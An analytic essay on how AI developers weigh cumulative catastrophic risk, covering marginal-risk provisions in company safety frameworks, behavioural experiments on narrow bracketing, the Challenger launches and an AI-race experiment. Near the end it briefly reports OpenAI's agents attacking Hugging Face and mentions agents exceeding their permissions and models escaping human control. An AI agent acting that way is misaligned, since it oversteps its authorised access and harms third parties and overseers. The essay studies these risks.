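Comparisons with competitors can also make Anthropic's standards stricter. If Anthropic has clear evidence that it is well ahead in building a model that could automate AI research, it must delay until it can make a strong argument that the catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead. If all its competitors at that level can make such an argument, Anthropic must match or exceed their overall risk reduction. It expects that it will often lack the information to know whether either situation applies.

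In April 2025, OpenAI added a provision that lets it lower the safeguards it requires for its own models if another developer releases a model with High or Critical capability and without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first rigorously confirm that this has happened and find that lowering its safeguards would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also announce the change publicly, keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's, and share information to prove that they are. Fortune (2025) reported that the provision drew criticism when OpenAI published it.

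This wording still seems to be in force, since OpenAI had apparently not published its promised update by mid-November. The conditions prevent OpenAI from knowingly becoming the least careful developer, but they set no minimum standard. If the least careful developer removed more safeguards, OpenAI could consider reducing its own again and still be more protective. It would have to decide each time that the overall risk would not rise "meaningfully", but several small reductions could each pass that test, just as models pass the 10 per cent rule.

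Google DeepMind's September 2025 framework has a narrower rule, which lets the company use weaker security against theft for a model whose abilities are not meaningfully different from those of publicly available models with weaker security. This makes more sense than lowering every safeguard, because a thief gains little by stealing a model when an equally capable one is free to download. Williams and colleagues believe that the EU's Code of Practice also permits comparisons with open models for security, but find it less clear whether developers may use such comparisons to justify weaker protection against misuse or accidents.

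### When one developer's restraint makes a difference

Two arguments support comparing a model with competitors' models. The first is that a developer's restraint may achieve little. If criminals can already get the same help elsewhere, a developer that refuses to provide it will lose customers without protecting anyone. The second is that restraint may do harm. Anthropic argues that if a careful developer pauses while others continue, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the careful developer would become less able to do safety research. Anthropic concedes in its policy that this situation has not yet arisen.

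The first argument is strongest when the ability being misused is already freely available. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) accepts that an open-weight model adds little risk if it only reproduces abilities people can already get cheaply elsewhere. But it warns that a comparison made on the day of release cannot establish how much harm the model will do later, because people can retrain a downloaded model in ways that weaken its protections.

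Williams and colleagues give three conditions for misuse to stay at the same level when a developer lowers its safeguards to match an equally capable competitor. Attackers must know that the competitor's model can help them, be able to switch to it easily, and gain nothing by using both models together. Each condition can fail. For example, a terrorist may have a ChatGPT account but never have heard of an obscure model that would help, and two models with different strengths may be more useful together than either is alone.

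The argument is much weaker for accidents. If a chatbot gives dangerous medical advice, its users are no safer because another chatbot gives the same advice. Weaker safeguards at a second company expose that company's users too, so the harm grows with the number of people who use either chatbot. The argument is also much weaker for loss of control, because each poorly protected model adds its own chance of escaping human control.

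A developer would also need to know what its competitors' models can do, how well their safeguards work, and how a change in its own safeguards would affect the total risk. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stronger protections in May 2025, it was still unsure whether the model had crossed a capability threshold. It would presumably know even less about a rival's model. A developer's mistakes may also favour itself, since commercial pressure gives it reasons to overestimate its own safeguards and underestimate everyone else's.

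Other industries make some use of marginal risk. European transport regulators apply a principle that a new system must not be more dangerous than the best existing one. But an AI developer that relaxes its safeguards to match a competitor is comparing itself with a less safe company. Williams and colleagues find it hard to imagine an airline persuading a regulator to relax its safety rules because a competitor had killed more passengers.

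The second argument, about who leads, is a good reason not to pause if the other developers are less careful and would continue regardless. But every developer can make the same prediction about the rest, and *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* warns that each company might then act recklessly partly because it expects the others to. In using the word "unavoidably", Anthropic assumes that the others would continue. Competitors do sometimes hold back, as OpenAI did with GPT-6.1 Astra, so at least some of the risk from their models is avoidable.

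### Krueger's objection and the replies

In 2026 the AI researcher David Krueger objected to judging AI developers by marginal risk. He argued that a developer can make any increase in risk acceptable, without slowing down, by dividing it into smaller steps. A rule could instead limit how fast the risk may rise, but Krueger had not seen anyone propose this.

Krueger also pointed out that several developers are raising the risk at the same time. If ten companies each raise it by 1 per cent in a month, the total rises by about 10 per cent, though each company can truthfully call its own share small. He compared this to a laboratory with such poor security that it has a 1 per cent chance each month of starting a pandemic. The laboratory's behaviour would still be unacceptable if a second laboratory were just as careless.

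Krueger's third point was that only three to ten companies build the most advanced models, so each company's share of the risk is probably at least about a tenth of the total. If the total is an unacceptable chance of human extinction, a tenth of it is probably unacceptable too.

One reply showed that the share can be much smaller. Suppose each developer has an 80 per cent chance of building an AI capable of killing everyone. The first to succeed decides what happens to the world, and there is a 10 per cent chance that its AI is safe enough. With two developers, the probability of catastrophe is (1 − 0.2²) × 0.9, or 86.4 per cent. With three, it is (1 − 0.2³) × 0.9, or about 89.3 per cent. The third developer adds less than 3 percentage points, even though it is one of only three.

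Krueger accepted that his estimate had been too simple, but the calculation still supports his main objection. Each of the three developers can say that it adds less than 3 points to the risk created by the other two. These additions total less than 9 points, but the total risk is 89 points, so the developers' accounts of their own marginal risk leave out about 80 points. If all three go ahead because their own contributions are small, they accept a risk that none of them has had to justify.

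Courts have faced the same problem with asbestos. Williams and colleagues describe a worker exposed to it at five mines, when exposure at any two is enough to cause a fatal cancer. Each mine's owner can say that the worker would have become ill even without the exposure at that mine. Courts in some places would still hold all five owners liable, because otherwise nobody would be responsible for the death.

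Another reply was that people who build advanced AI justify their work by the belief that their involvement improves the chance of a good outcome, not by its small marginal risk. Krueger answered that he was criticising marginal risk as an accepted standard, not the motives of particular people. The company policies support both sides. Anthropic must analyse the benefits of going ahead as well as the marginal risk. But its 2024 policy allowed it to lower safeguards specifically because doing so would add little to the risk, and OpenAI's provision also allows a reduction that adds little risk.

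The exchange also raised the possibility that developers could agree to stop. Krueger noted that if one project is dangerous enough, its developer has no selfish reason to proceed, since nobody gains from an 80 per cent chance of extinction. Each developer might then be willing to stop if it could be sure that the others would. Anthropic's commitment to match careful competitors could help provide that assurance, although a policy of lowering safeguards when a competitor does would make such assurance less likely.

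Krueger's point about small steps is correct wherever the baseline moves and nobody limits the total, but it is not an objection to every use of marginal risk. If a regulator measured each model against the technology of 2023 and limited the total increase, a developer would gain nothing by dividing an advance into ten releases. A single developer could still use a comparison with competitors to predict whether withholding a model would protect anyone. But the ten companies in Krueger's example would also need a shared limit, because the risks allowed under ten separate limits add up.

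## What experiments on repeated risky choices find

A developer that divides one advance into ten releases may find each release acceptable. People can also divide a risk this way without meaning to, because they judge each choice as it comes rather than the whole series. Psychologists and economists have studied such choices since the 1960s, mostly with small bets for money. They usually find that people take less risk when they judge favourable bets one at a time than when they judge them together. But when a bet nearly always pays a little and very rarely causes a large loss, judging each play separately can make people take more risk. Releasing an AI model looks more like this second kind of bet, and researchers have much less evidence about it.

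### One bet and a hundred

In 1963 the economist Paul Samuelson described a bet on a coin toss that he had offered to colleagues over lunch. A colleague would win $200 if he called the toss correctly and lose $100 if he didn't. One of them refused because he would feel the $100 loss more than the $200 gain, but he said he would accept if he could make a hundred such bets.

The colleague's offer is easy to understand, because a hundred bets win $5,000 on average and he would lose money overall only if he won 33 tosses or fewer, which happens about once in 2,300 series. But Samuelson proved that the colleague's two answers were inconsistent if he would refuse a single bet no matter how much he had won or lost on earlier ones. After 99 bets he would not want the hundredth, so he should prefer a series of 99 to a series of 100. For the same reason he should prefer 98 to 99, and so on down to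 no bets.

Psychologists explain the colleague's answers by loss aversion, the tendency to give losses more weight than gains of the same size. Suppose that each dollar lost counts as much to him as $2.50 gained. One bet is then worth

0.5 × 200 − 0.5 × 2.5 × 100 = −25

and he refuses it. Two bets together have a one in four chance of winning $400, a one in two chance of winning $100 and a one in four chance of losing $200. Their value is

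0.25 × 400 + 0.5 × 100 − 0.25 × 2.5 × 200 = +25

so he accepts them. The values differ because he may win one toss and lose the other. If he judges the tosses separately, the $100 loss outweighs the $200 gain. If he judges them together, he has won $100 and has no loss to feel.

One example of narrow bracketing is refusing every bet in a series that one would gladly accept as a whole. This can happen even when people know how long the series will be. *Myopic loss aversion* (Klos, 2013) describes an experiment in which Redelmeier and Tversky offered college students a bet with an equal chance of winning $2,000 or losing $500, to be played five times. When the students were given the odds for a single play and told it would be repeated, 63 per cent accepted. Among other students, who were shown the combined results, including a 3 per cent chance of losing $2,500 and a 3 per cent chance of winning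 $10,000, 83 per cent accepted. The two offers were identical, so some students had evidently not worked out the combined results of five plays.

In *Timid Choices and Bold Forecasts* (1993), Daniel Kahneman and Dan Lovallo argued that managers tend to treat each decision as unique and forget that they will make many more like it. A company with dozens of small, independent projects can expect the successes to pay for the failures, but a manager who judges each project alone may turn down good ones.

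Kahneman and Lovallo also described a mistake that works in the opposite direction. Managers who think of a project as unique pay too little attention to how similar projects turned out, so their forecasts are too optimistic. This optimism can cancel out or outweigh the caution. If AI developers make both mistakes, judging each release separately could lead them to accept either too little risk or too much.

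### Frequent checks and cautious bets

People also divide a series of risky choices by how often they check the results. In 1995, the economists Shlomo Benartzi and Richard Thaler used this habit to explain why shares had earned so much more than bonds over the previous century. Shares often fall over a month but rarely over twenty years, so an investor who dislikes losses and checks often will see many of them and demand a high return to hold shares. Benartzi and Thaler called this myopic loss aversion. They estimated that the returns were consistent with investors who weigh losses about twice as heavily as gains and check once a year.

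*An Experiment on Risk Taking and Evaluation Periods* (Gneezy and Potters, 1997) tested the idea on Dutch students. In each of nine rounds, a student received 100 units of money and chose how much to bet. The student had a one in three chance of winning 2.5 times the bet and a two in three chance of losing it, which gives an average profit of about 17 per cent of the bet. Some students bet and saw the result every round. The others placed the same bet for three rounds at a time and saw only the combined result. The students who decided every round bet 50.5 per cent of their money on average, and those who decided every three rounds bet 67.4 per cent.

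Loss aversion could explain this result. A student who judges one round at a time should refuse to bet if losses count more than 1.25 times as much as gains. A student who judges three rounds together should refuse only if losses count more than about 1.56 times as much, because one win covers two losses. This account is incomplete because it predicts that everyone will bet either everything or nothing, and most people bet an amount in between.

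In *The Effect of Myopia and Loss Aversion on Risk Taking*, Thaler, Tversky and colleagues (1997) had people divide money between a safe fund that behaved like bonds and a risky one that behaved like shares. Participants had to learn the odds from the results, which they saw for a month, a year or five years at a time. Those who saw monthly results had the most information, took the least risk and earned the least money. When the researchers raised every payoff so that neither fund could lose money, participants took more risk, which suggests that seeing losses had held them back.

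Haigh and List (2002), in *Do Professional Traders Exhibit Myopic Loss Aversion?*, found that professional traders were more sensitive than students to how the experimenters grouped the rounds. They had expected the traders to be less sensitive. They repeated the Dutch experiment with 54 people from the trading floor of the Chicago Board of Trade and 64 students, and paid the traders four times as much per unit to make the stakes worth their attention. Students bet 50.9 units when they decided every round and 62.5 when they decided every three rounds. Traders bet about 45 units when they decided every round and nearly 75 when they decided every three.

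Larson, List and Metcalfe (2016), in *Can Myopic Loss Aversion Explain the Equity Premium Puzzle?*, found a similar effect in a setting closer to ordinary work. They invited currency traders to try a new trading platform without telling them it was an experiment. Some saw prices every second and others only every four hours, though both groups could trade whenever they liked. The traders with infrequent prices put 33 per cent more into the risky fund and made 53 per cent more profit. The extra profit is weak evidence that taking more risk is wise in general, because the researchers had designed the fund to rise over time, and it rose exceptionally fast during one week.

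### Whether the effect is reliable

For a while, it seemed the effect might depend on the unusual bet Gneezy and Potters chose, which lost everything two times out of three. Few real investments do that. Beshears and colleagues (2017) used smaller gains and losses that accumulated from one period to the next, paid participants more than $200,000 in total, and found no effect.

*The Consequences of Narrow Framing for Risk-Taking* (Schwaiger, Strucks and Zeisberger, 2024) provides the best evidence that people take more risk when they decide less often, even when the details of the game change. The researchers recruited 2,245 students, far more than most earlier studies, and published their analysis plan in advance. One group played the original game, and the others played versions that changed the size of the gains and losses, the number of periods or the way returns built up. In all six versions,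 students who decided every three periods took more risk than those who decided every period. The difference ranged from 0.27 to 0.45 standard deviations, which is small to medium.

The most realistic version ran for 30 periods, and in each one the money invested either grew by 25 per cent or shrank by 10 per cent. Students who decided every three periods invested 12 percentage points more of their money. Schwaiger and colleagues argue that many earlier studies had too few participants to detect effects of this size reliably. But their own participants were students who typically spent ten minutes on the task and earned about €2.50.

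Researchers disagree more about the cause. In the original game, students who saw fewer results also had to commit to their bets for longer. *Causes, consequences, and cures of myopic loss aversion* (Fellner and Sutter, 2005) tested these two factors separately. Among students who saw every result, those who chose a new bet each round invested 33.3 units on average, while those who had to keep the same bet for three rounds invested 64.8. Showing the second group only the combined result did not raise their bets further. *Does commitment or feedback influence myopic loss aversion?* (Langer and Weber, 2008) also found that the length of commitment mattered much more than the frequency of results. But another team found that only the frequency of results mattered, and the currency traders responded to it even though they did not have to commit to a position.

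The distinction matters for AI because a developer decides about each release separately and can also withdraw a model. If commitment drives the effect, the freedom to decide again may make people more cautious. People seem to value that freedom. In another of Fellner and Sutter's experiments, students could pay a small fee to change how long their bets lasted. Of the 58 who started with three-round bets, 15 switched to one-round bets, while at most 4 of the 60 who started with one-round bets switched to three-round bets. Most students kept the bet length they were given, so an organisation's standard procedure could matter more than its staff's preferences.

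The effect can also persist when people trade with each other. *Evaluation Periods and Asset Prices in a Market Experiment* (Gneezy, Kapteyn and Potters, 2003) found that risky assets sold for more when traders received information less often and had less freedom to change their holdings. Competition between developers might therefore fail to correct a similar mistake, although an experimental asset market is very different from a race to release AI models.

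### When the loss is rare and large

In all these experiments, losses were common and favourable bets looked better when judged over a longer period. If releases were like that, a developer that judged them one at a time would be too cautious. But Langer and Weber (2005), in *Myopic prospect theory vs. myopic loss aversion*, predicted that some bets would look better when judged one at a time, and supported the prediction with an experiment. These bets resembled a loan to a risky borrower, which usually brings the lender a modest return and occasionally a large loss.

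Loss aversion alone cannot produce this reversal. Suppose that a person values a gain of x at x and a loss of x at −λx, where λ is a number greater than 1. On a graph, this is two straight lines that meet in a kink at zero. Each result is then worth its amount in money minus an extra penalty of (λ − 1) for every unit lost. If the person adds up several results before valuing them, gains can cancel losses and reduce the penalty, but they can never increase it. The combined value is therefore at least as high as the sum of the separate values:

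v(x₁ + x₂ + … + xₙ) ≥ v(x₁) + v(x₂) + … + v(xₙ)

This holds for every possible result, so it also holds on average, however rare or large the losses are.

Diminishing sensitivity can reverse the effect. Each further unit gained or lost matters less than the one before, so the difference between losing 10 and losing 20 feels larger than the difference between losing 1,010 and losing 1,020. Schwaiger and colleagues represent this by valuing a gain of x at x^0.88 and a loss of x at −1.6 × x^0.88.

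Take a bet with a 99 per cent chance of gaining 1 and a 1 per cent chance of losing 90, which gains 0.09 on average. With diminishing sensitivity, one play is worth

0.99 × 1 − 0.01 × 1.6 × 90^0.88 ≈ +0.15

and the person accepts. Someone who judges each play separately will accept it ten times. But ten plays judged together are worth about −0.8, so the same person would refuse the series.

Much of the change comes from the gains. Ten separate gains of 1 are worth 10, but a single gain of 10 is worth only 7.6. Gains are also worth less after a large loss. Nine gains of 1 are worth 9 by themselves, but only 7.4 when they reduce a loss of 90 to 81.

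Another possible cause is that people ignore small probabilities. If someone treats any chance of loss below 2 per cent as zero, each play looks like a sure gain. Over ten plays, the chance of at least one loss is 9.6 per cent, which the same person would take into account. This can reverse the effect even without diminishing sensitivity to gains and losses. The table compares the rules, with losses weighted by 1.6 in every row except the first.

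| How the person values the bet | One play | Ten plays, judged separately | Ten plays, judged together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average amount of money | +0.09 | +0.9 | +0.9 |
| Loss aversion only | −0.45 | −4.5 | −4.0 |
| Loss aversion and diminishing sensitivity | +0.15 | +1.5 | −0.8 |
| Loss aversion, ignoring chances below 2% | +0.99 | +9.9 | −4.0 |

Judging the plays jointly can lead to a better or a worse decision. The bet in this example gains a little money on average, so a person who cared only about the average would accept all ten plays, but the joint judgement would prevent this. If the loss were 100 instead of 90, the bet would lose money on average. A person with diminishing sensitivity would still accept it one play at a time, and the joint judgement would prevent that bad decision. These rules can help predict what people will do, but deciding what they ought to do requires another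 standard, such as expected harm.

The reversal is also fragile, because whether people accept rare large losses depends a great deal on how they learn about them. People tend to give small probabilities too much weight when they read them. Under the formula that Schwaiger and colleagues use, a stated 1 per cent chance of loss counts as about 4 per cent, so the person in the example would refuse even a single play. A developer that read "1 per cent chance of catastrophe" in a report might react the same way.

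### One trip or a lifetime

Car accidents show how much the period over which a risk is stated can matter. A driver's chance of dying on any one trip is tiny, and Paul Slovic, Baruch Fischhoff and Sarah Lichtenstein suspected that this was one reason few Americans in the 1970s wore seat belts. In *Accident Probabilities and Seat Belt Usage* (1978), they told some people that the chance of a fatal accident was about 1 in 3.5 million per trip, and others that it was about 1 in 100 over 50 years of driving, or about 40,000 trips.

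Although the two figures describe almost the same danger, 39 per cent of the people who saw the lifetime figure expected to wear seat belts more often, compared with about 10 per cent of those who saw the figure for one trip. People who saw the lifetime figure were also more likely to support a law requiring protection. These answers are weaker evidence than a count of people who later fastened their belts, because people can easily say they will be careful and then not be.

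In *Broad Bracketing for Low Probability Events* (2020), Shereen Chaudhry, Michael Hand and Howard Kunreuther found, in tests with money at stake, that people were more willing to buy insurance against rare disasters such as floods when the risk was stated over a longer period. For example, a house with a 1 per cent chance of flooding each year has about a 26 per cent chance of flooding at least once in 30 years. The cumulative risk of a series of releases is calculated the same way.

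Chaudhry and colleagues also asked whether the effect would wear off. Most people who buy flood insurance see no flood for years, and they might come to trust that experience more than a stated probability. Over six experiments, the effect of the longer period lasted even when people made repeated decisions and saw the results. But when the period was very long, people responded less to differences in the probability. A developer that reported a risk over a century might therefore alarm its board without helping it tell a 20 per cent risk from a 40 per cent one.

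These studies resemble release decisions more closely than the betting games do, because they concern rare harm and protection against it. They suggest that an AI developer's safety committee would ask for fewer safeguards if it read "a 1 per cent risk per release" than if it read "a 10 per cent risk over the next ten releases". Nobody seems to have tested this on such a committee.

### Learning about rare events by experience

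People often have to judge a risk from what has happened so far because they have no stated probability. Ralph Hertwig and colleagues compared choices made with and without stated probabilities in *Decisions from Experience and the Effect of Rare Events in Risky Choice* (2004). Some participants read a description of two options. The others pressed buttons on a screen to draw sample results from each option, as often as they liked, before making one choice that counted.

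In one problem, people could accept a certain loss of 3 points or take a 10 per cent chance of losing 32. Nearly two thirds of those who read the description chose the certain loss, compared with fewer than a third of those who had learned from samples. Participants gave the rare loss too much weight when they read about it and too little when they learned from samples.

This is partly because people drew few samples, typically about 15 across the two options. Someone who draws seven times from an option with a 10 per cent chance of a bad result has a 48 per cent chance of never seeing one. People who did see one also gave more weight to their latest draws, so an early bad result counted for less as good results followed it.

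Developers learn about their releases in both ways, by reading test reports beforehand and by watching what happens afterwards. After ten releases that each carried a 1 per cent risk, a developer would probably have seen no catastrophe, and its staff might conclude that the written warnings were exaggerated. Ten clean results prove very little, but executives working to a launch date, like Hertwig's participants, are not asked to do a statistical analysis.

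If the risk of each release is small, checking after every one could make a developer bolder, because it will nearly always find that nothing terrible has happened. In Gneezy and Potters's game, by contrast, participants who checked every round saw a loss two times out of three, which made betting feel unpleasant. The claim about developers is an inference from the odds, since participants in the experiments on frequent checking saw losses often.

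### Experts, committees and AI developers

There is almost no direct evidence about AI developers themselves. Roy-Stang and Davies (2025), in *Human biases and remedies in AI safety and alignment contexts*, review biases that could affect people who build AI, research its safety or make policy for it. For instance, a team might deal with the obvious dangers of a product before launch and set its safety goals too narrowly to catch the rest. Roy-Stang and Davies recommend experiments to test whether the biases affect such people as predicted.

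In the closest relevant experiment, reported in *The Risk-Taking Software Engineer*, Graf-Vlachy (2023) asked 124 contributors to open-source software projects to imagine that their project would be six weeks late. They could drop some features and recover two weeks for certain, or simplify the software's design, with a one in three chance of recovering all six weeks and a two in three chance of recovering none.

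Graf-Vlachy described the same options to some engineers as time recovered and to others as the remaining delay. Only 7 of the 63 engineers who read about recovered time chose the gamble, compared with 19 of the 61 who read about the remaining delay. The wording affected the choices of even technical people who work with numbers every day.

This effect differs from narrow bracketing because each engineer made only one decision. The engineers also had nothing at stake, and only about 9 per cent of those invited completed the survey. But their answers suggest that wording could affect release decisions. Executives might take a greater risk to avoid a delay if staff describe it as market share lost to a competitor than if staff describe an early launch as market share gained. A study of release decisions would have to test this.

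Expertise does not seem to protect people from myopic loss aversion. The traders in Chicago were more affected by it than students, and Schwaiger and colleagues list studies that found it in financial professionals and in teams that make decisions together. A committee of safety experts may therefore not be immune. Advice from an AI model may not solve the problem either. In a student thesis, *Myopic Loss Aversion (MLA) Revisited*, Wang (2025) repeated the Dutch experiment with agents based on DeepSeek and found that they too took less risk with frequent feedback.

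The results are harder to apply to decisions whose harm falls mainly on other people, because participants in the betting experiments gained and lost their own money. Loss aversion affects a decision only if the person deciding expects to feel the loss, and a developer would feel only part of the loss from a catastrophe. In the example with diminishing sensitivity, the person refused ten plays together when a loss cost 90. If someone else had to pay 40 of the 90, the ten plays together would be worth about +2.7 to the person deciding, who would then accept the plays whether they were offered together or one at a time.

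Developers also don't know the probabilities. Gneezy and Potters told students the exact odds, and the participants in Thaler's experiment could learn them because results came often. Slovic could turn a risk per trip into a risk per lifetime because there were records of millions of trips. No such records exist for AI catastrophes. When METR called the risk from Claude Opus 4.6 "very low but not negligible", it gave no probability that Anthropic could multiply by the number of releases. A vague phrase may also be easier to treat as zero than a number is, but these experiments did not compare the two.

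Finally, a catastrophe might end the series. Samuelson's colleague wanted a hundred bets because he could survive a bad run and win the money back. A longer series reduced his chance of losing overall from one in two to about one in 2,300. If a single loss is final, a longer series increases the chance of losing, and good results elsewhere cannot make up for the loss. A developer therefore can't use the experiments on favourable bets to argue that it is being too timid about catastrophic risk. Even Langer and Weber's loan-like bets are an imperfect guide, since a lender who loses one loan can make another. To imitate the developer's position more closely, an experiment would have to stop at the first large loss, take away the participant's earlier winnings, and make other people bear most of the loss.

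## Whether separate judgements have led to too much risk

The betting experiments suggest how a developer could accept too much risk by judging its releases separately. Whether any developer has done so depends on what "too much" means. It could mean more risk than the developer has said it will tolerate, more than it would accept if it judged the releases together, or more than the people exposed to the risk would accept.

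A developer can meet one of these standards and fail another. Suppose its policy allows a 1 per cent risk per release, while over ten releases its directors would accept at most 5 per cent and the public at most 0.1 per cent. Ten independent releases at 1 per cent each carry a cumulative risk of 9.6 per cent, so the developer has followed its policy but exceeded the other two limits. If the directors would instead have accepted 20 per cent, judging the releases together would not have changed their decision, and the public would still bear far more risk than it wanted.

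To judge whether a developer has exceeded its own risk tolerance, an outsider needs to know both the tolerance and the actual risk, and developers rarely publish either. Outsiders can check only whether a company followed its procedures and whether it changed its standards. Researchers could survey the public about how much risk it would accept, but comparing the answers with real releases would also require an estimate of the actual risk.

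Testing whether a developer would accept the whole series of releases is easier in one respect, because nobody has to know the true risk. A researcher could describe the same releases to the same executives, first one at a time and then together, and compare their answers. But the test requires the executives' cooperation, and no developer is known to have given it, so the available evidence is indirect.

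### The Challenger launches

The space shuttle Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after its launch on 28 January 1986, killing all seven people on board. Hot gas had escaped through a joint in one of its booster rockets. Two rubber rings, called O-rings, sealed each joint, and the designers had not expected hot gas to damage them. Engineers first found such damage after the shuttle programme's second flight, in 1981. NASA kept launching shuttles even as engineers found more damage after later flights.

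The sociologist Diane Vaughan called this the "normalisation of deviance" in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996). Staff at NASA and at Morton Thiokol, which made the boosters, repeatedly found damage, acknowledged that it raised the risk, studied it, concluded that the risk was acceptable and launched again. Each time, they came to regard more damage as normal, and they judged the next damaged ring against earlier damaged rings instead of the original design. A developer might similarly judge a new model against its last one.

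Vaughan found that the managers had mostly followed the safety rules despite pressure from the schedule. Many people had blamed them for breaking the rules to stay on time. The warnings had looked weaker at the time than they did afterwards, partly because flights with damage were mixed with flights that had none.

The physicist Richard Feynman, who served on the commission that investigated the accident, objected to how officials had used the earlier flights as evidence of safety. In *Personal Observations on the Reliability of the Shuttle* (1986), an appendix to the commission's report, he described a flight on which gas had eroded a ring by a third of its radius. In a test, a ring had failed only when someone cut it a full radius deep, so officials claimed "a safety factor of three". Feynman replied that the design allowed for no erosion, so any erosion meant that the engineers did not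 understand the joint and that the next flight might have more. He also found that the standards for approving flights had gradually become less strict.

Feynman reported that working engineers put the chance of losing a shuttle at about 1 in 100 per flight, while managers put it at 1 in 100,000. Over 25 flights, the engineers' figure gives a 22 per cent chance of at least one loss, and the managers' figure gives 0.025 per cent. Challenger was lost on the shuttle programme's twenty-fifth flight. The 24 earlier flights without a loss could not settle the disagreement, because they ruled out only loss rates above about 12 per cent per flight.

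Challenger's last launch was much more dangerous than most, so the disaster is not a pure case of small risks adding up. The night before, Thiokol's engineers advised against launching with the joints below 53°F (12°C), the lowest temperature on any earlier flight. Their managers withdrew this advice after NASA officials challenged it. The air temperature at launch was 36°F (2°C).

The people in that discussion looked mainly at flights with damaged rings, which had occurred in both warm and cold weather. The commission later included the undamaged flights and found that all four flights with joints at 63°F (17°C) or below had suffered damage, compared with three of the 20 at 66°F (19°C) or above. Dalal, Fowlkes and Hoadley (1989), in *Risk Analysis of the Space Shuttle*, calculated from such records that the chance of a catastrophic joint failure was at least 13 per cent at 31°F, their figure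 for the joint temperature that morning, and about 2 per cent at 60°F. NASA should have delayed the launch even if it had been the only one, but its officials needed to study all the earlier flights together to see this. Looking at a series can therefore improve a single decision as well as reveal the cumulative risk.

There are two reasons for caution in applying this history to AI. First, people study Challenger because it ended in disaster, and they less often study organisations that tolerated a fault and turned out to be right. Second, NASA had a design that ruled out damaged rings, so its engineers could recognise a deviation. AI developers train their models instead of designing them part by part, and have no comparable specification of what should happen inside a model. The closest equivalent may be a capability threshold, which the developer can redefine.

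### Near misses

Robin Dillon and Catherine Tinsley tested how people respond to lucky escapes in *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk* (2008). In one study, participants read about a manager who had made questionable decisions on an unmanned space mission. The decisions were the same in every version, but in one the mission succeeded, in another it failed, and in a third only good luck prevented a failure. Participants rated the lucky manager about as well as the successful one, and better than the one whose mission failed.

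In another study, Dillon and Tinsley asked participants to decide whether a vehicle on Mars should drive through a dust storm or wait, and told them the chance that driving would wreck its wheels. Some participants also learned that the vehicle had driven through earlier storms undamaged. These participants were more likely to choose to drive, although the stated chance of damage was the same. Dillon and Tinsley concluded that a near miss makes the same probability feel less dangerous.

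When nobody knows the probability of failure, a good outcome can be a sound reason to worry less. Suppose an engineer thinks a product is equally likely to be a dangerous kind, which fails on 10 per cent of uses, or a safer kind, which fails on 1 per cent. After ten uses without a failure, the chance that it is the dangerous kind falls from 50 to 28 per cent. But suppose the dangerous kind also shows damage on half of its uses, and the safer kind on one in 20. A single use that ends well but leaves damage should then raise the engineer's estimate from 50 to about 91 per cent. A manager who records only whether each use ended well would miss the damage and become more confident when they should be more worried.

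OpenAI made its review procedure stricter after its agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026, so it did not treat that incident as a success. But that was a serious breach that other people knew about. A smaller incident, such as an agent exceeding its permissions without doing harm, would better test whether a developer treats near misses as successes. To run that test, outsiders would need a list of such incidents and what the developer changed after each one.

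### A laboratory race

*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) reports the experiment that most closely resembles competition between AI developers. Fernández Domingos and Han recruited 471 people online, of whom 340 finished. Each participant played a company in a technology race against one other participant. In every round, each player chose "safe" or "unsafe" development. A safe choice moved a player forward one step, and an unsafe choice one and a half.

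Unsafe choices also earned players more in each round. Players earned 1 unit each if both chose safe and 2 units each if both chose unsafe. If they chose differently, the unsafe player earned 2.4 units and the safe player 0.6. The race lasted at least five rounds, and from the fifth round on, each round had a 20 per cent chance of being the last. When the race ended, the player in front won 100 units, worth £2, or each player won 50 if they were level.

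A player who won or tied could then suffer a setback and lose everything earned in the race. The chance of a setback was the share of rounds in which that player had chosen the unsafe option, multiplied by a maximum of 10, 60 or 90 per cent, which was fixed for each pair.

From the second round on, players chose the unsafe option 64.0 per cent of the time when the maximum risk was 10 per cent, 55.8 per cent of the time at 60 per cent, and 56.4 per cent of the time at 90 per cent. (A caption in the paper wrongly gives the opposite direction.) Fernández Domingos and Han had predicted that players would be more careful at 90 per cent than at 60 per cent, but they were not. A player's choice in a separate gambling task also did not predict how often that player chose the unsafe option. The higher rate of unsafe choices in the 10 per cent group is weaker evidence because the researchers added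 that group later and its members came from a different mix of countries.

At the highest risk, a winner who chose unsafe as often as the average player had about an even chance of losing everything. Some unsafe choices still made sense. In a nine-round race, if both players always choose safe, each earns 59 units. If one switches to unsafe for a single round, that player wins the race and earns 110.4 units, with a 10 per cent chance of losing it all.

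Fernández Domingos and Han also found, in one analysis, that the odds of a player choosing unsafe were about 2.4 times as high if the opponent had just done so. The evidence on falling behind is weaker than the paper's title implies. After both players had chosen safe, the one who was behind was more likely to switch to unsafe, but this result was statistically significant in only one of the two main versions of the analysis. After a player had chosen unsafe against a safe opponent, the estimate was that they were less likely to choose unsafe again if they were behind.

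The experiment cannot show that competition makes people take more risk, because every player had a rival. To test this, Fernández Domingos and Han would have needed a comparison group of players who each developed the technology alone. Each player also bore the whole loss from a setback, while an AI catastrophe would mostly harm people outside the company.

The experiment does not test narrow bracketing either, because all players chose one round at a time and could see their accumulated risk on the screen. The researchers could test it by having some players decide before the race how many unsafe choices to make, or by hiding the running total from some players. The results do show that people can keep making unsafe choices while they see the total, so publishing a cumulative figure may not be enough to make competing developers cautious.

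### Anthropic's dropped commitment to pause

Anthropic cites competition as an important factor in its decisions. In February 2026, it dropped its implied commitment to pause. According to GovAI, its main justification was that a company that paused alone would fall behind less careful ones.

Anthropic also redefined its threshold for AI research. A model would have crossed the lower of its two earlier thresholds if it could fully do the job of an entry-level remote researcher at Anthropic. Anthropic would then have had to make a positive case that it had reduced the risks to an acceptable level. The new threshold used the definition of the earlier, higher one, which was a model that could compress two years of AI progress, at the pace of 2018 to 2024, into one year. Anthropic no longer promised to make the case that the lower threshold had required.

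Anthropic made this change in the same month that it admitted it was becoming harder to show that Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached the threshold. The timing makes the change resemble the loosening of standards that Feynman found at NASA. But NASA's standards slipped gradually, while Anthropic announced and explained the change and kept its existing safeguards.

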